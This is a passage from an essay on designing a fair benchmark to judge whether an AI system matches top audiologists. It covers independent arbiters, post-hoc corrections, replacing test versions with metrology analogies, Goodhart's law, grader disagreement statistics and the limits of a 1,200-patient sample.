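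Someone still has to interpret the rules. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether a restaurant would "regularly" sell cultured meat by the end of 2021. As the deadline approached, it was unclear what counted as "restaurant" or "regularly", and an arbiter had to decide. Metaculus doesn't let authors rule on their own questions, and for the most important ones it can name a Resolution Council in advance. The audiology test has three panelists and two reserves, all named at registration. None of them helped write the rules, and none has a financial interest in an AI developer.

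### Correcting the test and replacing it

After the results are known, the panel may correct only errors that someone can establish without looking at the votes. If a technician finds that one clinic's equipment was miscalibrated, the panel drops that clinic's ten cases for both sides. It may also fix a program that departs from the registered formula. Wrong answer keys in mathematics benchmarks showed why such checks must cover every case, not only those the system lost. The panel may not change the margin, the definition of a top expert or the choice of patients, because nobody could convincingly show that the result had not influenced the change.

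*What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (2026) reports both kinds of problem. Its researchers corrected a denominator from 1,224 to 2,448 after the evaluation, and their software had shown results before the planned date. In the audiology test, such a correction would be allowed, but early results would void the test if anyone could still act on them.

Researchers disagree about what to do when the testing software has a fault. Cruz and Aji would disclose it, repair it and rerun every entry. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) disqualifies any reserved model that ran before the repair and restarts the test on a new one. This stricter rule is safer once people know the scores, because a repair may then favour someone. So the audiology organisers rerun the same cases if they find the fault before they count the votes, and start again with new patients if they find it later.

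A test also becomes outdated as treatments change, and its replacement must keep the same standard. Metrologists, who study measurement, had this problem with the kilogram, which until 2019 was the mass of a metal cylinder kept near Paris. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) published its conditions for a new definition years ahead, in *Recommendation 1 of the 14th CCM (2013)*. At least three independent experiments, using two different methods, had to agree within tight limits, and laboratories had to compare the new standards as directly as possible with the old cylinder. Even after the change, laboratories could not rely on their own kilograms until at least five experiments had agreed and given stable results in two consecutive comparisons (BIPM).

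The audiology organisers similarly run the old and new versions side by side for two rounds, with the same systems and experts. One round would be too few because, with 632 effective comparisons on each version, the difference between the two win rates would have a standard error of about 2.8 points, and a shift as large as the margin could go unnoticed. A concordance like the one for the new bar examination can then link the scores, but a pass on the 2027 version still counts only for that version.

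Better instruments alone don't justify changing a standard. The best new clocks are up to 100 times more accurate than the current definition of the second allows. Yet BIPM's *Draft Resolutions* for the October 2026 meeting left a new definition until 2030, because some mandatory criteria were unmet and experts disagreed about which atoms to use. At the same meeting, governments' representatives voted to stop adding leap seconds to world time from 20 May 2027 (Xinhua's *La CGPM décide de mettre en œuvre un UTC continu* (2026)). The people who build the clocks did not decide alone, and users got seven months' notice.

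For the audiology test, all three panel members must approve a correction. A larger board of audiologists, patients and statisticians, which includes no developers, must approve a new version, and the change requires at least six months' notice. The organisers never reuse a patient's file in a later test. They retire a version when its graders can no longer tell top experts from ordinary ones.

### Does a published target spoil the test?

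Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being good once people make it a target. Developers who know the rules of the audiology test will train for it, but they can't memorise patients who haven't yet visited a clinic. A system trained to assess every kind of new adult patient has learned to do the work.

Developers can also exploit luck by testing many systems. Cruz and Aji cite a finding that companies tested up to 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and disclosed only the best. If 27 systems each had a true win rate of 45 per cent, and therefore a 5 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one would pass is about 75 per cent (1 − 0.95<sup>27</sup>). Sending a single system to the final prevents this.

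The objection still holds in one respect, because a developer can train a system to please graders. They may vote for an assessment because its prose is confident and well organised, even if its diagnosis is weaker. Organisers can check both sides' assessments against the clinics' findings a year later, but the verdict will already have been announced, and many patients will never get a confirmed diagnosis.

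### What if top experts disagree?

When two top audiologists would treat the same patient differently, the win rate is a better test than an answer key of whether a machine matches them. Two equally good experts who disagree on every case would still each win half of the comparisons, so the system doesn't have to agree with anyone to match them.

Disagreement among graders does more harm, because it pulls every win rate towards 50 per cent. Suppose a grader picks the better assessment 82 per cent of the time, the figure estimated earlier for the graders of OpenAI's GDPval. A system whose work is truly better in 42.2 per cent of cases would appear to win 45 per cent, which puts it 5 points below an even split when the real gap is nearly 8. If three graders vote independently, the majority is right about 91 per cent of the time, and the same 45 per cent result would correspond to a real gap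 of about 6 points.

Adding graders reduces random error but can't settle a difference in values. Some audiologists recommend a hearing aid early, and others prefer to wait. If most graders favour one approach, a system that shares their preference gains votes without being more skilful. Organisers can publish results separately for each group of graders. The difference in values then no longer invalidates the test, but the overall verdict still reflects only what this mix of graders values.

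### Can 1,200 patients stand for a profession?

The hardest objection to answer is that a test on 1,200 new patients cannot cover everything an expert does. A condition that affects one new patient in 1,000 has a 30 per cent chance of not appearing in the test at all. If one patient in 20 needs an urgent referral, for instance because of sudden hearing loss, the test includes about 60 such patients. A system that caught all 60 could still miss up to 5 per cent of urgent cases in general. A larger sample of urgent cases would narrow that range, but the test would still leave out children, fitting hearing aids, and persuading reluctant patients to wear them.

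Salaudeen and colleagues argue that a test that can't support a broad claim may still support a narrower one. This is a better defense of a benchmark with only a few hundred questions than pointing out that licensing exams are just as short, because people who pass those exams have also had supervised training, which an AI system lacks.

Given this objection, no score on this test could justify the original wording, "matches top experts in audiology". A developer whose system passed could claim only that the system assesses new adult patients in writing about as well as the best tenth of the audiologists who volunteered. To claim more, the developer would need further tests of the omitted work, each with its own experts, margin and date.
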